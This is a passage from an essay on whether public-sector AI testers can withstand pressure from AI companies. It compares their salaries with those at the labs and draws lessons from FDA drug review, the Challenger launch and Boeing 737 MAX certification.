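The American gap is similar. In December 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, advertised for an AI research scientist at the center at $120,579 to $195,200 (NIST, 2025). By February, the range in NIST's *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems* (2026) was about one percent higher. OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026) and Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) allow a comparison with safety staff, who are closer to government testers than the labs' product engineers are. In an advertisement online in September, OpenAI offered more for a researcher on the safety training and evaluation of AI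 agents.

| Employer and job | Advertised salary | Date | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, AI research scientist | $121,785–$197,200 | February 2026 | no |
| Anthropic, alignment science | $350,000–$500,000 | March 2026 | yes |
| OpenAI, misalignment research | $295,000–$445,000 | April 2026 | yes |
| OpenAI, agent safety | $380,000–$500,000 | September 2026 | yes |

The lowest salary at either lab is about 50 percent above CAISI's highest, and the labs' highest salaries are 2.3 to 2.5 times CAISI's highest. These figures exclude equity, which can be worth more than the salary but whose value is not given in the advertisements. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, a proposal for a new federal laboratory, estimates total pay. It reports that new PhDs at AI companies often get twice the cap that applies to most federal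 workers, and that senior researchers get five times the cap or more. If the cap is the top of CAISI's range, that is nearly $400,000 for new PhDs and about $1 million or more for senior researchers.

Equity also makes it harder to move from a lab to government. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) lists pay caps, slow hiring and divestment rules, which can require officials to sell their shares, as reasons why government struggles to compete for AI talent. Divestment rules make testers more independent, but they also put off people who have worked at a lab and know best how its models are made.

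Traditional civil servants accept lower pay partly in return for job security, but the CAISI job offered little security. NIST warned applicants that they might face a one-year trial period, after which their employment would end unless they received written certification that keeping them served the public interest. During that year, a tester is in much the same position as the unprotected tester in the earlier table.

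Even a willing applicant may find no vacancy. The CAISI research notice said NIST had a "severe shortage of candidates" in the occupation, but by 30 September 2026 none of CAISI's six teams was hiring, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*. The center also employs only US citizens, which rules out many AI researchers whatever it pays.

### Models, computers and colleagues

Agencies can offset some of the pay gap with prestige. UK AISI offers recruits access to several companies' models before release, plenty of computing power, and colleagues who used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also promises direct influence on policy and the freedom to do research "without product pressure".

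Such offers can attract people who already have well-paid jobs. The Federation of American Scientists notes that many leading industry researchers have looked for university posts at far lower salaries to get more freedom in their research. But someone who takes a pay cut to publish papers has shown that they love research, and may not particularly want to confront a company or a minister.

The Zambian posters come closest to an experiment on prestige. The career version advertised promotion, membership of the national health system and contact with medical experts, while the service version advertised respect in the community and work with the local health post. The results therefore reflect status and colleagues as well as career prospects. The recruits attracted by the career version were no less prosocial than the others.

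Labs also offer some prestige that government can't easily match. Their staff work on new models during development, while government testers have to wait until the company agrees to share them. Computing power is less of an obstacle for an agency that only tests models. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that computing for evaluations costs millions of dollars a year, compared with tens or hundreds of millions to build a model as large as the industry's. But a researcher who wants to train the largest models will still have to work for a company.

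Government's main attraction for researchers, early access to models, also depends on the labs. If a lab withholds a model from UK AISI, the institute can't test it and has less to offer recruits. Prestige also adds to V, what the job is worth to the person who holds it. A tester or lab researcher who values early access to models has more to lose by objecting.

### Committed testers or too few experts

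The pay gap could mean that agencies employ unusually committed people, that they have too few people who can challenge a lab's evidence, or both. In the invented example above, if devotion (s) is spread evenly among people of ability 1.5, a job with M = 2 attracts 23 percent of them, and their average s is 0.89. Raising M to 2.5 attracts 40 percent, which gives the agency about three-quarters more experts to choose from, and lowers their average s slightly, to 0.80.

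Whether that is a good trade depends on how much expertise raises q, the chance that an objection changes the decision. Expertise can raise q because a lab can dismiss a weak test by saying, for example, that the tester used the model badly or misread the result. The protected government tester in the earlier table had a q of 0.02 and a threshold of $500,000. Suppose higher pay raises the value of the job from $500,000 to $750,000 and attracts an expert with a q of 0.04. The threshold falls to $375,000, so the expert would object more readily than the lower-paid tester unless the expert cared at least a quarter less about harm to others.

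But if nobody has to listen to the agency, expertise may raise q only slightly. With a q of 0.025, the better-paid expert's threshold is $600,000, which is worse than before because the expert has more to lose and almost as little chance of succeeding. Higher pay is therefore a better investment for an agency that has some authority over releases, or at least the attention of someone who does. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies to any others. If higher pay makes the job worth 50% more, q must also rise by at least 50% to keep the threshold from going up.

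A testing agency does not need thousands of staff, and a few very able and committed people might find most of what matters, which would make high pay less urgent. But in the Mexican experiment, more than half of those offered the lower wage turned the job down, even though it paid about what they were used to. AI researchers who joined a testing agency would be giving up half their salary or more, as well as equity.

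The pay cut is also weaker evidence of commitment than it seems, because it is a sacrifice only for someone who could have had the better-paid job. A researcher who left a lab for UK AISI has clearly given up higher pay, but one whom the labs rejected may be earning more than they would anywhere else. Some who do take a cut may also see it as temporary.

AI companies also appeal to applicants' sense of mission. Anthropic's alignment advertisement opens with the company's aim of making AI "safe and beneficial", and is addressed to applicants who care about making AI "helpful, honest, and harmless". The advertisement with a salary in pounds is aimed at people who "care about the impacts of AI". Advertisements are poor evidence of why people join, and companies have obvious reasons to describe themselves this way. But labs and government agencies are at least trying to recruit the same worried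 researchers, and the labs offer two or three times the salary.

Such high pay might, by Deserranno's reasoning, put off the most devoted applicants, who would take it as a sign that the company cares mainly about money. The effect is probably weaker at AI labs than in Uganda, because AI researchers know a lot about the labs before they apply.

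## Drug reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration

Drug reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are salaried public employees, like government AI testers. A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States without the FDA's approval, whereas AI testers have no such power. The agency has had some version of this power since 1938, so it has a long record of holds that companies badly wanted lifted.

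### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, joined the FDA in August 1960. About a month later, her supervisors gave her an application from the drug company Merrell to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. In her oral history for the FDA, Kelsey recalled that they chose it for her because she was new and a sleeping pill looked easy to review.

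If the FDA did not object within 60 days, approval was automatic and Merrell could start selling. Kelsey had no evidence that thalidomide was dangerous, and according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, she would have needed some to reject the drug outright. But a reviewer could also send a letter declaring the application incomplete and listing what was missing. The company then had to resubmit, which started a new 60-day period. Kelsey sent her first such letter on 10 November 1960.

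Kelsey had good grounds for holding the application. Merrell had sent reports from about 30 doctors, many of them closer to testimonials than to studies. The chemist on the case, who read German, found mistakes in the company's translations, and the pharmacologist questioned how well the body absorbed the drug. Any of the three reviewers could have held the application alone. Kelsey had also once reviewed papers for a medical journal, where she and her colleagues kept an informal list of doctors who sent in poor work, and she found some of the same names in the drug applications.

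In early 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had developed painful nerve damage after taking thalidomide for some time. She reasoned that if the drug could do that to an adult in a few months, it might also harm a fetus exposed to it for up to nine. She asked Merrell for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. The company had studied the drug only in late pregnancy and offered a warning label instead. In May she wrote to Merrell that the burden of proof lay with the applicant, and that the company had apparently known about the nerve damage but had not "forthrightly disclosed" it.

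Merrell had five tons of thalidomide in American warehouses, according to Warsh (2018), and its representatives telephoned Kelsey as often as three times a week. They also went to her superiors. After the May letter, the company's contact, Joseph Murray, called her boss, Ralph Smith, to complain that it was "somewhat libelous" and to ask whether she might reconsider it. Smith told him that the agency backed her, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. In September Merrell brought in Louis Lasagna, a respected advocate of controlled trials, as a paid expert for a meeting described in MDDUS's *Saving Marilyn*. The company also gathered its own investigators to argue for the drug. Kelsey recalled that they stopped criticizing the FDA when someone asked whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, because nobody had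 the data.

At the end of November 1961 Murray told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide over a possible link with birth defects. Merrell withdrew its application the following March. Worldwide, about 8,000 children were born with missing or malformed limbs. The FDA found 17 cases in the United States.

If Kelsey had let the first 60 days run out, thalidomide would have gone on sale in the United States about a year before the news from Germany. The United States had roughly three times West Germany's population, and WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports more than 2,500 affected German babies, so the American total could plausibly have reached the thousands.

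Even so, the hold did not keep the drug from all American patients. Merrell had given thalidomide to more than 1,200 American doctors for "investigational" use, telling some of them that approval was close and that they need not bother much with records. The FDA did not learn how widely the drug had been distributed until after the company withdrew its application. Ten of the 17 American cases involved these supplies. An AI company that gives an unreleased model to a large group of partners could weaken a hold in the same way.

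Kelsey is often cited as proof of what a public servant's character can achieve. She clearly had strong character, but she was also well placed to change the decision. Her letters went out under her own signature, her boss supported her, and she could hold up thalidomide's approval without proving that the drug was dangerous. Britain, where thalidomide was on sale, had no agency that reviewed drug safety before sale, so a British official with the same character could have done little more than write to a journal.

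Frances Kelsey did not assume that other reviewers would resist as she had. In a memo to her superiors about the pressure from Merrell, she pointed out that a reviewer who could not bear it could yield instead of quitting. She later said, "An experienced bureaucrat would not write that kind of memo."

### Deadlines that the companies pay for

Before 1962, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object. That year Congress changed the law to require the agency's approval. Over the next three decades, the usual complaint about the FDA became that it was too slow. In response, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 set up an exchange in which companies pay fees that help fund reviews, and the FDA aims to decide on nine in ten applications by a deadline. For a standard drug, the deadline was originally 12 months, and after 1997 it was shortened to 10. For drugs that promise a significant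 improvement on existing treatments, it is six months.

When Congress periodically renews the fees, it considers whether the agency has met its deadlines. By 2008 fees covered about half of the $680 million that the FDA expected to spend on reviewing new drugs that year, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. Reviewers don't lose pay for missing a deadline, but if the agency misses too many, it could lose tens of millions of dollars that pay for staff. Public employees can therefore feel commercial pressure even if they own no shares.

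In 2008 the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, tested whether the deadlines affected safety. They compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at any other time. They counted how many in each group later had a severe safety problem, meaning withdrawal from the market or a new "black-box" warning, the strongest kind on a drug's label.

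The FDA could not reproduce the study's numbers. One of its officials, Douglas Throckmorton, objected that the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. The study had put fewer than a third of its drugs in that group, so the two sides were evidently counting differently. Carpenter then admitted omitting "four or five" black-box warnings, said the FDA's own records had also missed many, and published corrected figures. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives both versions.

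| Version | Approved just before the deadline | Approved at other times | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | 14% of 97 drugs had a severe problem | 3% of 216 drugs | 5.3 |
| July 2008, corrected | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs | 3.4 |

The odds ratio is the odds of a severe problem in the first group divided by the odds in the second. The ratios in the table are calculated from the rounded percentages and are not adjusted for differences between the drugs. The correction considerably reduced the effect, but it remained large. However, the corrected percentages represent only about 13 drugs with problems in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few disputed warnings can change the result substantially.

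*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), a larger follow-up, showed how strongly the deadlines affected the timing of approvals. Among drugs with a six-month deadline, those still under review were eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the chance of approval had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Reviews from before 1992 show no such jump. After adjusting for the disease, the novelty of the drug and the company's experience, drugs approved just before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons.

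Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, who is an FDA economist, reanalyzed the follow-up. They reported data errors and missing variables, and after correcting both, they found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and safety problems. The FDA had an interest in that answer, but the objection about missing variables is reasonable. Doubtful drugs probably take longer to review, so they could cluster near the deadline even if nobody rushed. Carpenter and colleagues could control for a drug's novelty but not for its reviewers' level of concern.

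It is also unclear whether reviewers gave in to pressure. Janet Woodcock, then the FDA's drug chief, told reporters that the agency "won't approve a drug if we are not ready", and that it could always refuse (CTV News). A refusal before the deadline counts as an on-time decision and sends the work back to the company. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the damage may come at the end of a review, when staff settle the label's warnings and risk-management plans. If so, the deadline was harmful mainly because it left too little time to write good warnings, and a reviewer as stubborn as Kelsey might have made the same mistakes.

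Some of the rush may have little to do with companies. A research brief from the Cato Institute (2021) describes a similar surge of approvals at the ends of months and years, when no formal deadline applies. A company's safety team with quarterly targets would probably behave much the same way.

### Aducanumab

FDA reviewers often disagree with each other, even about drugs that the agency later approves. In 2021, senior officials approved aducanumab, Biogen's treatment for Alzheimer's disease, against the advice of the agency's statisticians and outside experts.

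Biogen had run two nearly identical trials and stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis suggested they would fail. When the remaining data came in, high-dose patients in one trial had declined 22 percent less than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other trial, high-dose patients did slightly worse than those on placebo. Biogen argued that the positive trial reflected the drug's true effect.

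FDA officials then worked with Biogen on how to interpret the data. In *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), the staff of two House committees counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between them in a year. The FDA and Biogen also wrote a joint briefing document for the advisory committee, the panel of outside experts that would assess the drug, although each side normally writes its own.

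The FDA's clinical reviewers favored the drug, but its statistical reviewer, Tristan Massie, concluded that the evidence did not show that the drug worked. In November 2020 the agency asked the committee whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence of effectiveness, given everything else known. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain, and nobody voted yes.

In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab anyway, on different grounds. It used accelerated approval, which allows a drug on to the market if it changes a biological marker that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The marker was amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's and that aducanumab removes. Officials had told the committee that they were not using amyloid in this way, so the committee never voted on whether they should. The head of the agency's biostatistics office had opposed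 any kind of approval at an internal meeting in April.

Three committee members resigned in protest. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year and later halved it. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted coverage to patients in clinical trials. Few people ever took the drug, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024.

Massie and Kelsey both worked for the FDA and had similar doubts about the evidence, but Kelsey could hold a drug by signing a letter, while Massie could only advise. Kelsey noted in her oral history that the division director now sends the letters to companies. Alzheimer's patients and their families, who had almost no other treatments, also pressed for approval. Officials who sided with them may have believed that they were serving the public, and no one could have predicted from a high score for public service motivation which side an official would take.

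The experts who resigned were part-time advisers with careers elsewhere, so they gave up little by leaving. Their protest did not reverse the approval, though it probably made insurers more skeptical. A public insurer's refusal to pay limited the drug's use more than the FDA's dissenters did.

### Cuts, vouchers and departures

Since 2025, much of the pressure on reviewers has come from the government itself. The FDA lost many staff that year through layoffs and early retirement, and in November 2026 it still had more than 1,000 open jobs, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026). The agency was rebuilding its drug and biologics divisions, while companies were finding the agency harder to deal with. If there are fewer reviewers and deadlines stay the same, each reviewer has less time per drug, which is what worried Carpenter.

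In June 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced priority vouchers for companies whose drugs served national priorities. A voucher was meant to shorten a review from the usual 10 to 12 months to one or two, and senior officials would meet to make the decision. Richard Pazdur, a veteran cancer-drug regulator, became head of the FDA's drug center in November 2025 and announced his retirement about three weeks later. The press reported that he had questioned whether the voucher scheme was legal. Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the agency had quietly shelved the scheme by November 2026.

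In July 2025, after patients died of liver failure, the FDA asked Sarepta to stop shipping Elevidys, a gene therapy for a fatal muscle disease that was already on sale. Sarepta at first refused to stop shipments for some patients, then agreed. Families who wanted the treatment protested, and political activists attacked Vinay Prasad, the head of the FDA's biologics center, who was responsible for the hold. Ten days after its request, the FDA concluded that the death of a boy in Brazil was unrelated to the treatment and said that shipments could resume for patients who could still walk. Prasad left the agency the next day and was back within two weeks. In November the FDA added a black-box warning and limited Elevidys to patients who can walk, which kept the hold in place for those at greatest risk.

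Makary's own tenure ended abruptly in May 2026, and temporary appointees have run the agency since (Gardner 2026, *The week in charts*). In November the White House withdrew its nominee to replace him. Analysts quoted in *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton* (Gardner 2026) did not expect the withdrawal to disrupt the agency's work. They may be right about routine reviews, but a reviewer in a dispute with a company needs a superior who will back them, as Ralph Smith did, and a temporary superior has less reason to take that risk.

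Nobody can yet measure what these changes have done to drug safety. Problems can take years to appear, and the drugs the FDA approved in 2025 and 2026 have not been in use long enough for anyone to repeat Carpenter's comparison.

### Caution that looks like public spirit

Reviewers who delay a drug may be protecting themselves more than the public. If a drug harms people, journalists can find the victims and ask who approved it, but when a good drug arrives two years late, the people who died waiting rarely knew that it could have saved them. In 1974 the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, complained that he could not find any case where a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug.

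A small model shows how much this could matter. Let

- p be the chance that a drug is harmful;
- H be the harm if the FDA approves a harmful drug;
- B be the benefit that patients lose if the FDA holds a good one;
- a be the share of H for which the official takes the blame;
- b be the share of B for which the official takes the blame.

The public is better off with a hold when p·H > (1 − p)·B. An official who cares only about avoiding blame holds when

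p·a·H > (1 − p)·b·B

or, rearranged, when

p > b·B / (a·H + b·B)

Suppose H and B are equal, so that the public would want a hold whenever p is above 50 percent. If the official takes the blame for 90 percent of the harm from bad drugs and 10 percent of the benefit lost from good ones, the official holds whenever p is above 10 percent. Every drug with a p between 10 and 50 percent then stays off the market, which harms patients. These numbers are invented, but delay does real harm. Research that the Mercatus Center summarizes found that companies were less likely to develop drugs for diseases where the FDA's reviews took longer, so some of the cures lost to delay are never submitted for review.

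Kelsey's case doesn't show whether reviewers are public-spirited or just cautious, because either motive would have led her to withhold approval. The aducanumab decision is more informative. Officials who feared only being blamed for a bad drug would have rejected it, since their advisory committee's opposition gave them an easy justification. The FDA approved it because delay also had visible victims, represented by an organized lobby. AIDS activists had put the same pressure on the agency in the 1980s.

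User-fee deadlines have a similar effect. As Carpenter and colleagues point out, everybody can see a missed deadline and the penalty comes quickly, while the consequences of a poor decision are uncertain and may take years to emerge. In the model, this raises b and lowers a. With b at 90 percent and a at 50 percent, the official holds only when p is above 64 percent, a threshold that is too lenient. Depending on the rules, the same person can be too cautious or too lax.

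For an AI tester, *a* could be low. Investigators can often trace a birth defect to a pill, but they may struggle to show that a cyberattack depended on a particular model, and it would be harder still to show that a particular test should have caught the danger. But a company that has to wait knows exactly what the delay costs and can complain to ministers. So the excessive caution that critics see in drug regulation may not carry over to AI, and a government that wants cautious testers cannot rely on fear of blame to make them cautious.

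### Reputation as a motive

In his book *Reputation and Power* (2010), Carpenter argues that FDA officials work to protect the agency's reputation, meaning what outside audiences such as doctors, scientists, patients, companies and Congress believe about its abilities and intentions. A good reputation leads companies and courts to defer to the agency, and it gives staff a professional standing that a government salary cannot. His explanation therefore doesn't depend on officials caring much about patients or money.

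This motive is broader than fear of blame, because an agency can also improve its reputation by being right. The thalidomide case improved the FDA's reputation more than any other episode. After the *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story in July 1962, President Kennedy gave her a medal, and Congress unanimously passed the stalled drug reforms within months. Later reviewers had a reason to defend the reputation they inherited for catching dangerous drugs.

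An agency like the FDA might wait before approving a drug partly because a later withdrawal would publicly show that it had made a mistake, while asking for another study rarely embarrasses the FDA. Kelsey made a similar but more practical argument. She said that taking back an approval was tedious, so it was better to sort out every problem first.

But different audiences want different things. Carpenter and colleagues write that deadlines put the agency's long-run reputation for reliable expertise in conflict with its short-run reputation for prompt action and its interest in staff and funding. When the FDA approved aducanumab, it pleased patient groups but lost the respect of many scientists. Concern for reputation will support a hold only if the audience officials care about most wants one.

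The theory is also hard to test. Almost any FDA decision pleases somebody, so it is easy to say afterwards that officials were protecting their standing with that audience. The theory explains long-run habits, such as the reluctance to risk a withdrawal, better than it predicts what the agency will do with a particular drug.

A new AI testing agency starts with very little reputation to protect. It could build one by finding dangers that a company had missed, but it will get little public credit if it reports them privately to the company. AI companies also care about their reputations, which depend partly on safety and partly on having the best model available. Concern for reputation can therefore push their staff towards releasing a model as easily as towards holding it back.

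## Engineers and officials in the Challenger launch and the Boeing 737 MAX

If public employees resist pressure better than company staff do, government agencies should usually be more cautious than companies when the two disagree about safety. In January 1986, however, a contractor was more cautious than NASA, the US space agency, about launching the space shuttle Challenger. The contractor's engineers advised against the launch, but its managers withdrew the advice after NASA managers challenged it. In the case of the 737 MAX, Boeing wanted approval, and managers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, sometimes sided with the company against the agency's own specialists.

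### The seals and the cold

The company Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two booster rockets in segments. Each joint between segments had two rubber rings, called O-rings, to keep hot gas from escaping. At ignition, the pressure opened the joint slightly, and the primary ring had to move into the gap and seal it within a fraction of a second. Rubber is stiffer when cold, and Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared sealing the gap with a cold ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. If the primary ring sealed too late, the joint might already have opened too far for the secondary ring to work.

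The forecast for the launch on 28 January was 26°F. On the coldest earlier launch, in January 1985, the O-rings had been at about 53°F. After that launch, engineers found jet-black grease between the rings of both boosters, a sign that gas had got past the primary ring. But gas had also got past the primary ring, to a lesser extent, on a launch at 75°F. When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He had been trying since October to get better data on cold O-rings.

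The flight records contained stronger evidence than anyone presented that night. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which investigated the disaster, looked at all the earlier flights, including those with no damage to the seals. All four flights with O-rings at 63°F or below had damage, compared with only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is

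(7/24)·(6/23)·(5/22)·(4/21) ≈ 0.003

or about one in 300. This overstates the evidence somewhat, because the dividing line comes from the same data. Still, a chart of all 24 flights would have been much harder to dismiss than a comparison of two.

### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

Thiokol's engineers raised the problem in a call with NASA at 5:45 p.m. the day before the launch. Judson Lovingood, a manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, understood them to be recommending a delay. He told his superior, Stanley Reinartz, that NASA should not launch if Thiokol persisted, and suggested warning Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle program. Reinartz later testified that he himself decided not to take the matter to Aldrich's level.

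In a second call, at 8:45 p.m., Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Joseph Kilminster, who ran the company's booster program, said he could not recommend a launch either. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, disputed the reasoning. He objected to adding a new launch rule the night before a launch and said it might force NASA to wait until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

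Hardy's statement gave Thiokol's executives something close to a veto. In the earlier condition for objecting, their q (the chance that objecting changes the decision) was nearly 1. To use that veto, they only had to repeat what they had already said. Instead, Kilminster asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted half an hour.

About ten engineers and four executives took part in the private discussion. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint for the executives, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease. Both gave up when they saw that nobody was listening. According to Boisjoly, no engineer spoke in favor of launching. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive present, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four executives then made the decision themselves.

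At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing with the NASA managers there. He pointed out that even if NASA rejected the 53°F limit, it had supposedly qualified the boosters only down to 40°F. The managers told him the decision was not his concern.

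Challenger lifted off at 11:38 the next morning, when the temperature was 36°F, and broke apart 73 seconds later. All seven people on board died.

Lund said he changed his mind because NASA had reversed the burden of proof. Thiokol was used to having to show that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening he felt he had to prove they would fail, which he couldn't do. An engineer who thinks a seal has a one-in-ten chance of failing can't prove that it is safe or that it will fail, so the decision depends on which of the two he has to prove. The law supported Frances Kelsey when she told Merrell that the burden of proof lay with the company, whereas Thiokol's engineers had only a custom that NASA's managers could abandon in one evening.

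### The customer and the schedule

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves "to accommodate a major customer". Thiokol was the only supplier of the booster motors, and NASA had been considering a second one. Mason denied that NASA's remarks had much influence on him. He said the discussion had brought out that an O-ring still sealed in tests after engineers cut an eighth of an inch out of it. But those tests did not address the engineers' main worry, that cold would slow the ring down. Lund admitted that Hardy's reaction had made him wonder what he had missed. Commercial pressure seems the more likely explanation, and the executives could have had the contract in mind without anyone mentioning it.

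NASA had no shareholders, but it depended on Congress for money every year. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how keeping to the launch schedule helped the agency secure its funding. NASA declared the shuttle "operational" after four test flights and planned to launch more often, without the resources to do so. As the number of flights rose, it cut its safety staff. Those who remained were public employees, but their funding and authority came from the agency that wanted to launch, and they had no means of running their own tests.

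The officials with the most authority testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. They were Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore and the launch director, Gene Thomas. Thomas said he would not have launched if he had known. That is easy to say after a disaster, and the engineers never got the chance to put their case to him.

### What happened to the engineers

Boisjoly's complaint about the night before the launch was that nobody listened. He accepted that managers had the right to decide after hearing an engineer's advice, and he saw no point in doing more. The penalties came after the launch, when he and McDonald told the Commission what had happened. According to the Online Ethics Center, McDonald alerted the Commission to the teleconference.

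Thiokol moved McDonald and Boisjoly to lesser duties. After commissioners and members of Congress protested, the company restored McDonald's position, and he led the redesign of the joints. Some colleagues shunned Boisjoly, who went on sick leave within months and did not return. He later sued the company without success.

The managers who had favored launching also faced consequences. Vaughan writes that those at NASA were transferred or took early retirement. But they could not have expected this on 27 January unless they expected the shuttle to fail, so the risk to their careers gave them little reason to be careful. Anyone who objected that night, however, could be fairly sure of annoying an important customer.

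### Vaughan's explanation

Vaughan at first thought the launch was a case of misconduct. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that the Commission's report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers". After reading the original documents in the National Archives, she concluded that NASA's managers had mostly followed the agency's procedures, which had gradually led them to accept a dangerous flaw.

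Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. When hot gas first eroded an O-ring, engineers investigated, decided that the seal still had a margin of safety, and made a repair. The next shuttle often came back with less damage or none, so the repair seemed to have worked. When damage recurred, it either fell within the range they had already accepted or came from conditions that seemed unlikely to repeat. Each safe return strengthened their belief that erosion was tolerable.

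NASA did stop flights for problems it recognized as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct. It kept flying with problems that the shuttle seemed to be surviving, because the schedule did not allow the time and money for a thorough investigation. In 1985, after a secondary O-ring showed erosion, NASA placed a formal restriction on further launches, which Mulloy then waived for six flights in a row. The Commission treated the waivers as a failure of safety management, but Vaughan describes them as a routine way to handle a familiar problem.

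Thiokol had also been part of this system. On 9 January, Kilminster signed a certificate that the boosters were ready to fly, and it did not mention the O-rings. Less than three weeks later, the company proposed a 53°F limit. Hardy and Mulloy saw this as contradicting years of Thiokol's own assurances, so they could be sincerely appalled without being reckless.

Vaughan's explanation fits NASA's managers better than it fits Thiokol's. Thiokol's executives had heard their engineers explain the danger and had accepted their advice, so habit alone can't explain why they abandoned it within half an hour. Her account does allow for pressure, since the schedule was one reason NASA kept accepting the flaw, but it gives less weight to Thiokol's wish to please its customer.

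NASA's loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 supports her view, because this time nobody was trying to please a customer. Foam from the fuel tank had struck the shuttle on every mission, and NASA had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. After a large piece hit Columbia's wing during launch, worried engineers asked for satellite images of the damage. NASA managers turned them down (Vaughan, 2006, *NASA Revisited*), and Columbia broke up on its return, killing all seven people on board.

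After Challenger, the Commission recommended a headquarters safety office with direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office without that authority. Safety staff at each space center still got their funding from the activities they were supposed to oversee. AI testers who approve one slightly flawed model after another could gradually lower their standards, as NASA did, and a government salary would not prevent it.

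### How Boeing approves its own airplanes

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both times, a new flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The FAA had certified the design in March 2017.

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it lets the manufacturer's employees do much of the work on its behalf. It used this arrangement, called delegated certification, for the MAX.

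1. Boeing applied for approval, and the FAA decided which checks to keep for its own engineers and which to leave to Boeing.
2. Boeing's design engineers carried out the analyses and tests needed to show that the plane met the FAA's rules.
3. Other Boeing employees, then called authorized representatives, reviewed the delegated work. Their approval counted as the FAA's.
4. An FAA office supervised Boeing's approval unit, and the FAA issued the certificate for the design.

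Boeing chose and paid the authorized representatives, who reported to Boeing managers. Under an older arrangement, the FAA had appointed individual company engineers, who dealt directly with the agency's technical staff. During the MAX's development, Boeing vice president Beth Pasztor headed the approval unit and was also responsible for safety, security and compliance in the airliner division.

An authorized representative who refused to approve a design was using a regulator's authority against the company that set their pay. Evaluators inside AI labs are in a similar position, but they usually have no such authority.

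The case for delegation is that the manufacturer's engineers know the airplane best, but the regulator then depends on them to pass on bad news. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), some authorized representatives knew about the test, but none told the FAA.

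### Pressure inside Boeing

In November 2016, while the MAX was going through certification, Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives, whose approval stood in for the government's. The House Transportation Committee reported that 39 percent of those who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent were worried about the consequences of reporting it. Those who perceived pressure did not necessarily give in to it, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. The FAA opened two investigations into possible undue pressure, in June 2019 and March 2020, according to Claims Journal (2020).

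The best-documented objection at Boeing came from Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington. In June 2018, when 38 unfinished airplanes were parked outside the factory, he wrote to Scott Campbell, the head of the 737 program. Pierson warned that exhausted employees under schedule pressure were bypassing established procedures, and he asked Campbell to stop the production line for a while.

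Campbell answered the next morning that quality came before schedule, but it took Pierson more than five weeks to get a meeting. Pierson, a retired naval officer, told Campbell that the military would stop work in such conditions. By Pierson's account, Campbell replied that the military was not a profit-making organization. Boeing kept increasing production. The *Seattle Times* reported that when work groups at the plant asked about a pause, managers told them it would hurt suppliers, airlines and the share price.

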